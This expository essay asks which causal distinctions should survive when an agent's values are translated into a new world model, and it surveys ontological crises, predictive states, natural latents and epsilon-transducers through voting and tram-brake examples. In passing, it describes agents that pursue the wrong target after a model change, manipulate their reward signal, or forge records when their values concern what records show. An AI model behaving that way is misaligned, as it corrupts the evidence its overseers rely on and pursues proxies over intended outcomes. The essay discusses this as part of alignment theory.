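# Prediction or intervention: which causal distinctions should survive when values are translated between world models

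## World models, values and causal questions

A world model is an agent's representation of how the world works. The agent uses it to predict what will happen and to judge which outcomes are better. It usually judges outcomes with a utility function, which gives each one a number for how desirable it is. These outcomes are defined in terms of the model's states and objects, which may no longer exist when the agent replaces the model with a better one. Value translation means restating the old utility function in the terms of the new model.

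A translation between world models can preserve every prediction and still lose facts about cause and effect, and some values depend on those facts. For example, people care who caused a harm, whether that person could have prevented it, and whether they are dealing with a person or a mechanism. Researchers in artificial intelligence, statistics and the philosophy of causation have done work that bears on which causal distinctions a translation should keep, but the question remains open.

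### When a utility function loses its inputs

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a standard statement of the problem. De Blanc uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of its environment. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces its ontology and its original goal is not clearly defined in the new one. He imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent's utility function does too. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model might not refer to them at all. The agent cannot plan until it works out what its goal means in the new model.

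When an agent's world model changes, its old values can make it crash or leave it running but pursuing the wrong thing. Wei Dai's essay *Ontological crisis in humans* describes a robot that collects spare change around a house, with a utility function defined over everyday objects. A prankster upgrades its world model to particle physics, and the program crashes because the utility function no longer receives the inputs it was written for. *Ontology identification*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent built to pursue diamonds, whose hypotheses all describe worlds made of classical atoms. After observing quantum experiments, it adopts the hypothesis that somewhere an enormous computer made of atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. It then pursues diamonds in the universe that houses that computer, rather than the ones its designers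 had in mind.

One way to avoid the problem is to define utility over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whenever its model changes. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, works this way. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because people who build agents care about changes in the environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

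He builds a map, φ, from the new model to the old one. Each model takes the agent's action as input, moves to a hidden state with some probability, and emits an observation. The map sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's utility is the expected utility of the old states it maps to. The translated utility function is U∘φ, where U is the original utility function.

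To choose φ, he pairs it with a return map and scores how well the pair lets each model simulate the other. He translates a state from the new model into the old one, applies an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction for the same action. The score adds up the mismatches over all actions and in both directions, plus any mismatch in predicted observations. A program then searches for the pair of maps with the lowest total.

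He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, wants to stand at the right end, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map the search found sends each end to the matching end and splits the middle square almost evenly between the two old interior squares, with probabilities 0.503 and 0.496. The translated goal is still to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

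The corridor is an easy case because both models have a right end and the agent can see it. The same map gives an odder result if the agent instead wants to stand on the second square from the left. The translated utility is then 1 on that square and 0.503 on the middle one. Giving the middle square about half credit is a decision about values, and here it results from a search over matrices.

### Why a canonical target is attractive

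De Blanc called his method ad hoc. Its search found several local optima, and he reported the best of ten runs. An agent that stopped at a different optimum could end up with different values. The maps also lose information on a round trip. A state that starts on the second square of the old corridor returns to it with probability 0.851. The method does not guarantee that an agent which changes models twice will reach the same values as one that goes straight to the final model. Later work is more precise about parts of the problem. For example, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives an exact definition of a linear translation between two ontologies, but such a definition does not by itself settle which translation to use when there are several.

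A canonical target would settle which causal distinctions should survive translation. Such a target is a representation uniquely determined by stated conditions, so that values from any model can be translated into it without arbitrary choices. Wei Dai motivates the search for one by noting that many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so a translation scheme has to be principled enough to satisfy them. He adds that there may be no such scheme, because evolution made human world models a hodgepodge.

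A canonical target could be defined by what the models predict, since rival models of the same world should at least agree on that. But models that make the same predictions can still differ internally. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) asks whether the internal variables of two such models must translate into one another, or whether an alien mind could divide up the world in ways that human concepts cannot express. Two prominent proposals base the target on prediction. One is the epsilon-machine, which is the minimal predictor of a process. The other is the natural latent, a kind of hidden variable for which Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that translation is possible.

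The drawback of uniqueness is that if two situations correspond to the same state of the target, every utility function on the target must value them equally. The target's usefulness therefore depends on which distinctions it keeps. *Ontology identification* makes the related point that an agent considering arbitrary sequence-predicting programs has no general rule for finding the diamonds inside such a program, whereas a causal model can at least represent "the cause of a picture of a diamond".

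A unique target does not make translation neutral either. An agent that values carbon and then learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, still counts. The same essay compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. In both cases, the facts of chemistry or anatomy don't settle the question without a value judgment.

### Causal models and three levels of question

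A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value from its direct causes and from unobserved background factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter, where the igniter is 1 if someone presses it and 0 otherwise. How well the meat cooks equals the flame times a variable for whether there is meat on the grill. The equations have a direction, so the flame depends on the igniter but not the reverse.

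An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. It replaces that variable's equation and leaves the other equations unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes it do(X=x). Someone who pours kerosene into a gas grill and lights it with a match has intervened on the flame. The meat cooks accordingly, but the gas knob stays where it was. Despite the word "do", an intervention need not involve human action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, it is a suitably external causal process.

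Questions about a causal model fall into three levels: what an observer sees, what follows an action, and what would have happened had things gone differently. The numerical answers can differ greatly between levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an invented drug. The drug helps patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else. Physicians tend to prescribe it to patients with hypertension, which in this population occurs only in resistant people.

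- *What an observer sees.* Of the patients who took the drug, 74 percent survived, against 32 percent of those who did not. The drug looks helpful.
- *What follows an action.* If a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25 percent would survive. If the official withheld it from everyone, 40 percent would. On average the drug kills.
- *What would have happened.* Among patients who went without the drug and died, about 2 percent would have lived had they taken it.

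One difference between the last two levels is that questions about interventions are usually about the future, according to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), while counterfactual questions are about events that have already occurred. That makes counterfactuals hard to test, because no experiment can give the drug to the patients who have died.

### Two votes that always match

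A smaller example shows which causal facts matter for values. Ann and Ben each vote 0 or 1 with equal probability, and their votes always match. At least three causal models fit this pattern. In model 1 Ben copies Ann, in model 2 Ann copies Ben, and in model 3 both follow a third person. In each model, a fair coin toss, U, determines the leader's vote.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
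| Equations | Ann = U, Ben = Ann | Ben = U, Ann = Ben | Third = U, Ann = Third, Ben = Third |
| Chance that Ben votes 1, after an observer sees Ann vote 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that Ben votes 1 under do(Ann=1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that Ann votes 1 under do(Ben=1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that Ben would have voted 1 had Ann voted 0, when both in fact voted 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who only watches sees two 1s half the time and two 0s the other half, whichever model is true, so more observations will not help them tell the models apart.

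Forcing Ann to vote 1 distinguishes model 1 from models 2 and 3, but doesn't distinguish those two from each other. In model 1 Ben's equation is unchanged, so he still copies Ann and is certain to vote 1. In model 2 the intervention cuts the link from Ben to Ann, and Ben still follows the coin. In model 3 it cuts the link from the third person to Ann, and Ben's vote is still a fair toss. Separating models 2 and 3 takes an intervention on Ben's vote.

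The last row is a question about the past. In models 2 and 3 its answer is 1, while an intervention before the vote would leave the chance at 0.5. The answers differ because the observer has already seen Ben vote 1, which reveals how the coin fell, and a different vote from Ann would not have changed the coin.

Suppose someone thinks a vote deserves less weight when the voter copied it. That person discounts Ben's vote in model 1, Ann's in model 2, and both in model 3. A target that records only forecasts of the votes must treat all three models the same, so it cannot express this preference, which was clear in the original models.

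### Equivalence under a set of interventions

The voting example compares whole models, but an agent that already has a model more often needs to compare histories within it, where a history is the record of everything so far. Suppose that one of three things happens on Monday, before a vote on Tuesday: Ben promises to copy Ann, Ann promises to copy Ben, or both promise to follow a third person. Each of the three possible histories on Monday night sets up the causal structure of one of the three models.

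Let I be a set of interventions on what comes after the history. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent under I if, for every intervention i in I,

P(future observations | h, do(i)) = P(future observations | h′, do(i)).

Equivalent histories can be grouped into a single state of a target representation. A utility function on that representation can assign two histories different values only if they belong to different states.

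Passive prediction is the case where I contains only "do nothing". Doing nothing replaces no equation, so the condition reduces to P(future observations | h) = P(future observations | h′), which *Prediction Processes* (Shalizi, 2016) gives as the condition for two histories to be predictively equivalent. In the causal literature, Bareinboim and colleagues similarly note that one can read an ordinary probability as involving a tacit empty intervention. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011) defines a similar equivalence between causal graphs, which reduces to observational equivalence when the only intervention is the empty one.

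If "do nothing" is the only intervention, the three Monday histories form a single group. Adding do(Ann=1) splits off the history in which Ben promised to copy Ann. Adding do(Ben=1) as well puts each history in its own group. Adding interventions can split groups but never merge them.

Keeping "do nothing" in the set is useful even when the set contains many other interventions. In a fourth history, Ann and Ben make no promises and each tosses a separate coin. Under either do(Ann=1) or do(Ben=1), this history behaves like the one with the third person, because the unforced voter votes 1 with probability 0.5 in both. Only observation without intervention shows that the votes match in the history with the third person but often differ in this one.

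De Blanc's corridor also fits into this scheme. His score compares the two models action by action, so it goes beyond passive prediction, but the only interventions it covers are the agent's own moves. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) defines the epsilon-transducer, which groups histories in a similar way for systems with inputs. Comparing the models by action would not help an agent that cannot influence Ann or Ben, because none of its moves would reveal who follows whom.

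The central question is whether some set of interventions groups histories finely enough for values about responsibility and agency, and what justifies choosing that set over a larger or smaller one. If the only intervention is "do nothing", the target is simple, but the groups don't distinguish who led whom. Richer sets preserve more distinctions, but then we must say which interventions belong in them. Another approach is to stop grouping histories by their responses and instead require the map between models to preserve causal structure, so that an intervention in one model corresponds to an intervention in the other with a corresponding effect.

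### What the values are about

Some values concern who caused an outcome, so they depend on actual causation, which is whether one particular event in fact brought about another. This is awkward for the definition of equivalence, which considers only how histories respond to future interventions. Suppose the promises lapse after Tuesday's vote and have no later effects. By Wednesday the three histories respond alike to every further intervention, so no choice of I will separate them. But Ben copied Ann in only one of them, and someone who cares about that will want the difference kept. Even the full causal model leaves room for dispute. Halpern and Pearl point out in *Causes and Explanations* that one event can count as a cause of another in one model but not in a closely related one.

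Other values concern what an agent could have done. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives "What if I had acted differently" as the typical counterfactual question. Suppose a single vote is enough to carry a harmful motion, and Ann and Ben both vote for it. In model 1, Ann could have stopped the motion on her own, because Ben would have copied her. In model 2, only Ben could have stopped it. In model 3, neither could, because the other's vote would still have carried it. But it would be strange to infer that neither vote contributed to the result in model 3. What a person could have prevented therefore differs from what that person caused, and a target that keeps one may lose the other.

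Other values depend on whether something is an agent. Levine suggests testing a thermostat by connecting its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns up the air conditioner and the room gets colder. It works toward its target temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. An agent that kept succeeding through such rewirings would need a model of what each mechanism does.

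We can test Ben in a similar way. In model 1 he might be a person who wants to agree with Ann, or a relay that repeats her signal. Setting Ann's vote can't distinguish the two, because both match her every time. But suppose someone swaps the two buttons on the voting machine and puts up a notice saying so. The person reads the notice and presses the other button, while the relay presses the same one as before, so their votes now differ. The swap changes the rule that turns a press into a vote, so a set of interventions that only fix votes does not include it.

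## The view that prediction is enough

The simplest choice is to include no interventions beyond "do nothing", so that an agent restates its values over states defined by forecasts alone. Mathematicians have proved that no smaller set of states predicts as well, and that any two agents who build the states from the same forecasts get the same ones. Theorems also support natural latents. Most of this work was not about values, so applying it to value translation needs further argument.

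### Predictive states

Any forecaster works from some summary of the past, such as last week's average temperature. A summary is sufficient for prediction if it keeps all the information that the past contains about the future. Write I[A; B] for the mutual information between A and B, which is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. A summary is then sufficient when

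I[future; summary] = I[future; past].

The predictive state of a history h is the set of all histories that give the same forecast as h:

ε(h) = {h′ : P(future | h′) = P(future | h)}.

A fair coin has one predictive state, because no run of tosses changes the forecast. A signal that repeats every seven days has seven, one for each day of the cycle.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that predictive states are sufficient, minimal and unique. Sufficiency is almost immediate because all the histories in a state give the same forecast. The forecast from the state alone is an average of these identical forecasts, so knowing which history occurred would not improve it.

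The states are minimal because any other sufficient summary η determines them. If η grouped together histories from two different predictive states, its forecast for that group would blend two different distributions. A blend is more uncertain than its components are on average, so η would predict worse than the full history does and would not be sufficient. Each group in η must therefore lie inside a single predictive state, which means that ε = g(η) for some function g.

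The minimal summary is also unique. If η is minimal too, it must be a function of the predictive state, η = k(ε). The functions g and k are then inverses, so the two summaries group histories in the same way.

A small exception is that two minimal summaries can differ on histories that have probability zero. Shalizi and Crutchfield treat this as harmless because nobody ever observes such a history. But an intervention can bring about a history that never occurs on its own, such as a vote in which Ann and Ben disagree.

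An agent that tracks predictive states can discard the history. Suppose the observation a follows each of two equivalent histories. Because the histories are equivalent, a has the same probability after each, and so does "a, then F" for every later event F. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the probability of F after a, so that is also the same for both histories. The next state therefore depends only on the current state and the new observation. The states and these transitions make up the epsilon-machine.

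According to *Prediction Processes*, Shalizi's online notes, people have independently invented versions of this construction at least six times, in fields from the philosophy of science to machine learning. That is some evidence that the target doesn't depend on the conventions of one theory. But it is minimal only for the hardest task, predicting futures of every length. An agent that cared only about tomorrow could merge more histories and predict just as accurately.

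### Why "causal state" is a misleading name

The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young called these classes "causal states" in 1989, and computational mechanics still uses the name. Shalizi, a student of Crutchfield's, writes in *Prediction Processes* that physicists use the word "causal" much more casually than statisticians do. The construction involves selecting among trajectories that occur naturally, he writes, "not making certain trajectories happen".

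Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causality" in what they call an "extremely weak sense", taken from David Hume, in which one kind of event causes another if the second always follows the first. They replace "always follows" with a fixed probability distribution over what follows. An advantage of this definition is that observers can check whether it is met from data alone.

The voting example shows how weak Hume's sense of "cause" is. If Ann votes an hour before Ben, Ben's matching vote always follows hers. By Hume's standard, Ann's vote causes Ben's, even in model 3, where both follow a third person and forcing Ann to vote differently would not change Ben's vote.

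The name has some basis. Given the predictive state, the past and future are independent, and statisticians look for this same "screening-off" pattern when they infer causes from data. Shalizi calls the resemblance suggestive but says it doesn't guarantee that the states are causal.

### Natural latents

Predictive states summarise a history that both agents have seen. World models also contain hidden variables, or latents, that explain what the agents see. Two models that make the same forecasts can have very different latents. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell ask when a latent in one model must be a function of the latents in another.

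Suppose a human and an AI have each learned a model of two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two models give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, which they call agreement on observables. They also assume that the latent in each model accounts for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

- *Mediation.* The parts are independent given the latent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). The rolls of a die with an unknown bias are an example, because they are independent once the bias is known.
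- *Redundancy.* Each part is enough to determine the latent: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). If the parts are patches from a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant to the extent that any one patch reveals it.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. One can determine it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and the detailed states of distant chunks are nearly independent given the temperature.

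The main theorem is that a mediator M determines any redundant variable R. In the exact case, the parts X₁ and X₂ are independent given a value of M, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal R, so R is independent of itself given that value, which is possible only if it is constant. Each value of M therefore determines a single value of R.

A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it. It is also a mediator, which makes it the smallest mediator. Two natural latents over the same parts determine each other and differ only in their labels, so natural latents are unique in the way a canonical target must be.

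Suppose the human wants a guarantee that Λ can be translated, meaning that it is a function of the AI's latent, whatever that latent turns out to be. If Λ is natural, the guarantee holds, because the AI's latent is assumed to be a mediator. If Λ is not natural, the guarantee fails. X₁ is itself a mediator between X₁ and X₂, since nothing about X₁ remains uncertain once it is known, and X₂ is one for the same reason. The AI could therefore use either part as its latent. Λ is a function of the latent in both cases only if it can be recovered from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

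The guarantee covers the worst case. A concept that isn't a natural latent may still translate into a particular AI's model, but the human can't count on this in advance.

Both theorems tolerate small errors. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who flips a coin 1,000 times, notes the median result, and then does the same again. The coin's bias is unknown, and all biases are equally likely at the start. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches, but the first median is only nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines the first median to within about 0.12 bits.

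### When natural latents exist

Every process of the kind that Shalizi and Crutchfield study has predictive states, but many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if the parts are independent given some quantity that each part determines on its own. Suppose that Ann and Ben vote the same way 90 percent of the time, and that all four combinations of votes occur. The only quantity that each vote determines is then a constant, and the votes are still correlated given a constant, so there is no exact natural latent. Ann's vote is a poor approximation to one, because knowing Ben's vote leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, out of a possible 1.

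A predictive state always mediates between the past and the future, and the past always determines it. It is a natural latent between them only if the future determines it too. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that this happens exactly when the information needed to specify the state equals the information that the past and future share. The seven-day signal meets this condition, but a gas usually doesn't. Shalizi and Moore (2003), in *What Is a Macrostate?*, calculate that specifying the fluctuating internal energy of a cubic centimetre of argon takes 33.3 bits. Only 28.9 of those bits help to predict its energy from one millisecond to the next, and later observations can't recover the other 4.4.

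The proof for epsilon-machines covers rival summaries that an agent could calculate from the history. The proof for natural latents also covers rival hidden variables that no agent could calculate from what it has seen, but applies to fewer situations.

### A flawed proof and a new one

Wentworth and Lorell call the latents defined above deterministic, because each part determines the latent. Their earlier work used a looser kind, stochastic natural latents, for which each part only needs to give as much information about the latent as all the parts together. A stochastic latent may contain randomness that no part reveals. For example, the shared vote paired with an unrelated coin toss would qualify, although another agent could never recover the toss from the votes. The guarantees for stochastic latents are therefore weaker.

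Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever there is an approximate stochastic natural latent, there is also a deterministic one that is nearly as good. The exact case is easy to prove, but attempts to prove the approximate case failed. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes one attempt, in which counterexamples showed that the error from one step had no upper limit, though evidence from particular cases still favoured the conjecture. Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof in April 2025. Four months later they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, then found that one step was invalid and could not repair it.

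The forum version of *Natural Latents* still describes the problem as open, but this is out of date. A notice on the post with the failed proof now reports a new proof, a year later.

The translation theorems use the deterministic definition, so they do not depend on this conjecture. Its proof lets them apply more widely, because a researcher who finds a good stochastic latent now knows that a deterministic one also exists, with the stronger guarantee.

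### The argument for values

The argument for basing values on predictions is that if two agents observe the same world for long enough, their forecasts should converge, because observations correct bad forecasts. Nothing corrects the hidden variables in their models in the same way, a problem that Wentworth and Lorell trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A translation that relies on anything beyond prediction therefore relies on something the agents may not share, and no observation they have both made could settle a dispute about it.

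*Prediction Processes* explains David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick's theorem that a forecaster who keeps only a sufficient summary of the data can do as well as one who keeps all of it, whatever loss function scores their mistakes. A loss function is a utility function with the sign reversed, so an agent whose values concern future observations can keep just the predictive state and do as well as if it kept all the data. Its designers don't need to know those values in advance.

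Prediction is enough for a forecaster whose guesses don't affect what happens. An agent also needs to know how its actions will affect the world, and forecasts of an undisturbed process may not include that.

The defender can extend this view to values about responsibility, even though they may not seem to concern future observations, because agents choose what counts as an observation. Ann's diary can count as one, and so can the results of experiments on the voters or the way other people treat Ann once they learn what she did. If it matters who led, that fact will usually leave traces like these, and an agent that predicts the traces will need to distinguish the cases.

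Shalizi and Moore describe scientists as working in much this way. Scientists begin with whatever they can measure. If the past still helps to predict the future once the current measurements are known, they look for more variables until it no longer does. A magnet's response to a field, for example, depends on the fields applied to it earlier, but an observer who also measures the magnetisation can ignore that history.

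The same account shows that the target is canonical only relative to a choice of observables. Once an observer has chosen the observables, the system's dynamics determine the predictive states, but different choices usually lead to different states. A fluid has one set of predictive states for someone who measures its density at every point and another for someone who measures only its total energy. As Shalizi and Moore put it, "Nature has a definite answer; but Nature has no preferred questions." An agent that needs to translate its values still has to decide which observables to use.

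### Moving a system between cells

Shalizi and Moore also connect predictive states to physical changes in a system. They represent a gas's complete microscopic state as a point in the space of all possible arrangements of its molecules. An observer sees only a coarse function of that point. Each observation narrows the point down to a region, and a sequence narrows it further. The region for "x, then y" contains the points that look like y now and looked like x one step ago. Since predictive states group sequences of observations, they also divide the space of arrangements into cells.

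*Prediction Processes*, which credits much of this argument to Moore, adds that manipulating the system so that it moves from one cell to another changes the distribution of future observations. Moving it within a cell may change something else, but not that distribution. The cells therefore show the minimum structure the system needs to produce what observers see.

If this is right, a passive predictor already makes every distinction that would matter to someone who could experiment on the system. Shalizi also cites a result by Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt that causal groupings are almost always coarser than predictive ones.

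The claim about moves within a cell depends on how someone makes the move. Suppose the observations are tosses of a fair coin, and the exact positions of its molecules determine how it lands. Every history gives the same forecast, so there is only one cell. Yet someone with fine enough control could move a few molecules and turn the next toss from tails to heads without leaving the cell. The claim is guaranteed to hold only if the move keeps the natural distribution of the details inside the cell. Interventions on the votes don't meet this condition. In model 2, forcing Ann to vote 1 can combine her 1 with a 0 from Ben, which never occurs without intervention.

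### Who led?

The matching votes satisfy every condition of the translation theorem. Let X₁ be Ann's vote and X₂ be Ben's. All three models assign the same probabilities to the votes, so they agree on observables. The shared vote is redundant because either person's vote reveals it, and it is a mediator because neither vote can vary once it is known. It is therefore a natural latent in all three models.

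In each model, the coin toss U explains why the votes match. As the theorem implies, U determines the shared vote, because U and the shared vote are always equal. An agent that wants the motion to pass can switch between any of these models and keep that preference.

An agent that gives less weight to a copied vote can't do the same. The natural latent is either 0 or 1, and neither value indicates who led. Adding the coin toss to the description doesn't help, because Ann's vote, Ben's vote and U have the same joint distribution in all three models. Wentworth and Lorell draw diagrams with arrows, but they use them to describe how a distribution factors, not which variable would respond if someone changed another.

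### What richer observables require

The defender replies that the example leaves out too much. Real votes come with conversations, diaries and earlier meetings, and an agent that observed these would learn who led. This is often true, but it depends on which records exist and who can read them.

Suppose the agents are unsure who led, and both Ann and Ben wrote the answer in their diaries. Let X₁ be Ann's vote and diary, and X₂ be Ben's vote and diary. The pair "shared vote and leader" is now a natural latent, since both facts can be inferred from either variable alone, so the reply succeeds. But if only Ann kept a diary, the leader can't be inferred from X₂. With the variables divided this way, the natural latent is then only the shared vote, and the guarantee no longer covers the leader.

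A single record is enough to keep two histories in separate predictive states, but it has to last. Histories with different leaders give different forecasts as long as Ann's diary survives and someone may read it later. If she burns it and no other trace remains, the histories merge into one predictive state, as they did once the promises lapsed, even though the agent read the diary before it burned.

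Diaries can also be wrong. If Ann led but every surviving record names Ben, the agent's predictive state is the same as if Ben had led and the records were accurate. A value about who led therefore becomes a value about what the records show, which gives the agent a reason to forge them. De Blanc raised the same worry about utility functions defined over sensory inputs.

A model with the wrong causal structure is less likely to predict the results of experiments correctly. Suppose that on some days an experimenter tosses her own coin and sets Ann's vote to match it. The effects of forcing Ann's vote then show up in ordinary observations, so someone who only watches can learn whether Ben copies Ann.

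To read the results this way, the observer must know that the experimenter's coin affects Ann's vote and nothing else, and that nothing else affects the coin. If the experimenter were secretly setting Ann's vote to match Ben's, the two votes would match every time and Ben would appear to be copying Ann. Passive data can't rule this out without some prior causal knowledge. Someone also has to run the experiments. If nobody ever does, they have probability zero in the process the agents observe, and agents with identical forecasts can disagree completely about how the experiments would turn out.

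The defender could keep adding observables, but then the target would lose the simplicity that made it appealing. Shalizi and Moore put the full microscopic state of a cubic centimetre of argon at 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits and its internal energy at 33.3 bits. An agent has to stop adding observables somewhere between the two, and where it stops depends on which distinctions it cares about.

The reply also requires the agents to agree on more. At first they needed to share only their forecasts of undisturbed votes, but to determine by experiment who led, they must also share forecasts of what Ben does when someone else sets Ann's vote. Those are forecasts of responses to intervention, and an agent could build them directly into the definition of a state instead of waiting for an experimenter to supply the data.

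## The view that states should record responses to action

An agent can define its states by how the world would respond to each action it might take. Two histories share a state only if they lead to the same forecast under every sequence of actions, including sequences that nobody will carry out. A passive predictor assigns those sequences probability zero, so they don't affect its states. Like predictive states, these states are minimal and unique. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed defining an agent's values over them directly.

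### States for a system with inputs

*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* extends the epsilon-machine to systems that someone acts on, which Barnett and Crutchfield call channels. A channel receives a sequence of inputs and produces a sequence of outputs, possibly with some randomness, and each output can depend on everything that came before. A history is now a record of past inputs and outputs. Histories h and h′ share a state if, for every sequence of future inputs,

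P(future outputs | future inputs, h) = P(future outputs | future inputs, h′).

These states and the transitions between them make up the epsilon-transducer. As with the epsilon-machine, an agent that tracks the state can discard the history.

One could instead treat each input and output as a single paired observation and build an ordinary epsilon-machine from the pairs. Two histories would then share a state if

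P(future inputs and outputs | h) = P(future inputs and outputs | h′).

This joint forecast combines what the operator will do with how the system will respond, so calculating it requires knowing the operator's habits. The two constructions are easy to confuse because both kinds of state are called "causal states". *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) separates an agent's policy from its environment's responses, but its formal definition uses the joint forecast.

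Joint states can be too fine for our purposes. Suppose an operator presses a button only when a decorative lamp is lit. The lamp has no effect on what the button does, but it predicts whether the operator will press, so it separates two joint states that the transducer does not distinguish. Joint states can also be too coarse, because if the operator never presses the button, they omit every difference that only a press would reveal.

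Barnett and Crutchfield prove that the transducer's states, like predictive states, are sufficient, minimal and unique, but for predicting outputs from inputs.

### The disconnected brake

Suppose there is an even chance that someone disconnected a tram's brake overnight. In the morning a light flashes once, red if the brake is disconnected and green if it is connected. After that, the two cases look the same unless the operator pulls the brake lever.

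If the operator never pulls it, the tram rolls on after either colour. Both histories therefore lead to the same forecasts and fall into one predictive state, which takes 0 bits to specify.

If pulling is allowed as an input, a pull stops the tram with probability 1 after green and probability 0 after red, so the histories split into two states. These are equally likely, so specifying the tram's state takes 1 bit. An agent that wants the tram to have a working brake can express this preference over the two states, but not over the single predictive state.

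The states differ because they have different forecasts for a pull of the lever, even if the operator never pulls it. This is the main advantage over passive prediction.

The state complexity of Barnett and Crutchfield's NOR channel is also 0 bits in one case and 1 bit in another, but here the difference comes from the inputs. The channel outputs 1 if the current and previous inputs are both 0, and 0 otherwise. It has two states because the next output depends on the previous input. If the input is always 1, the channel stays in the state "previous input was 1", and its complexity is 0 bits. If a fair coin determines the inputs, the channel spends half its time in each state, and its complexity is 1 bit.

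The constant input leaves one of the NOR channel's two states unvisited, but the states remain distinct because a single 0 would take the channel to the other state. State complexity measures how much information it takes to specify the current state under a given input process, so it can be low even when the transducer makes many distinctions. In the tram example, the light puts the system in either state with equal probability, so the transducer's complexity is 1 bit even if nobody pulls the lever. The figure of 0 bits came from the predictive states, which merge the histories.

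A transducer is therefore unique once the channel is known, but observing the channel under one kind of input may not be enough to identify the channel. For example, if an operator never pulls the brake lever, the records are consistent with a tram that has perfect brakes and with one that has no brakes. Barnett and Crutchfield give a more abstract example in which infinitely many channels turn the same input process into the same output process.

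### How other models reduce to the transducer

Two agents may have world models with very different internal states. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, show when such models reduce to the same transducer. They want to test AI agents in simulated worlds before deployment, and they ask how much of the real world a simulation can leave out without the agent being able to tell.

This view starts with an interface, which gives the probability of each sequence of outcomes for each sequence of actions. A world model is a set of hidden states that produces this interface, and many models can produce the same one. For example, a robot handles a deck of 13 cards. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. A full model tracks the exact order of the cards, which has about 6.2 billion possibilities. But swapping two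 red cards never changes what the robot sees, so a much smaller model produces the same interface.

Bisimulation shrinks a model by merging states that behave alike. Two states can merge if, under each action, they give the same probabilities for the next outcome and for moving to each merged group.

Rosas and colleagues prove that bisimulation turns every predictive world model into the epsilon-transducer. A model is predictive if its state holds no information about future outcomes beyond what the history contains. A model whose state includes the true order of the cards isn't predictive, because that order determines colours that the robot has had no chance to learn.

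A model with such hidden facts can still be translated in two steps. First, the agent replaces the hidden state with its beliefs, which are the probabilities of each hidden state given the history. These beliefs are predictive. Then it merges beliefs that lead to the same forecasts for every sequence of actions. Any two agents with the same interface reach the same states this way, whatever models they started with.

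The second step is the one that matters for values. An agent can calculate the expected utility of each belief under its old utility function. If two beliefs with different expected utilities merge, the agent's old preference between them is lost. A robot that wants a red card on top loses nothing, but one that wants the queen of hearts on top can't express this in the transducer, because the robot can never tell the queen from another red card.

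The transducer is the smallest predictive model, but other kinds of model may be smaller. Barnett and Crutchfield describe a channel that two hidden states can generate but whose transducer has infinitely many states. An observer can't be sure which hidden state the channel is in, so it has to track a probability that can take infinitely many values. Choosing the transducer as the target therefore means choosing states that an agent can calculate from its history, even when a model with hidden states would be simpler.

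### Kosoy's instrumental states

Rosas and colleagues note that their construction is the same as Kosoy's "instrumental states". Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) starts from agents that care about things they don't perceive. For example, Alice, who lives in Dominica, donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. She may never see the result, but someone could measure it.

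Kosoy contrasts this with a reward that nobody could measure. An agent has two buttons. One leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which, and it receives the same observation whatever it does. If both possibilities are equally likely at the start, the agent can expect a reward of only 1/2 on each step, however much experience it gains. An agent that knew the right button would get 1 on every step after the first. Kosoy compares the agent to someone who cares about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition makes no difference to how the world behaves.

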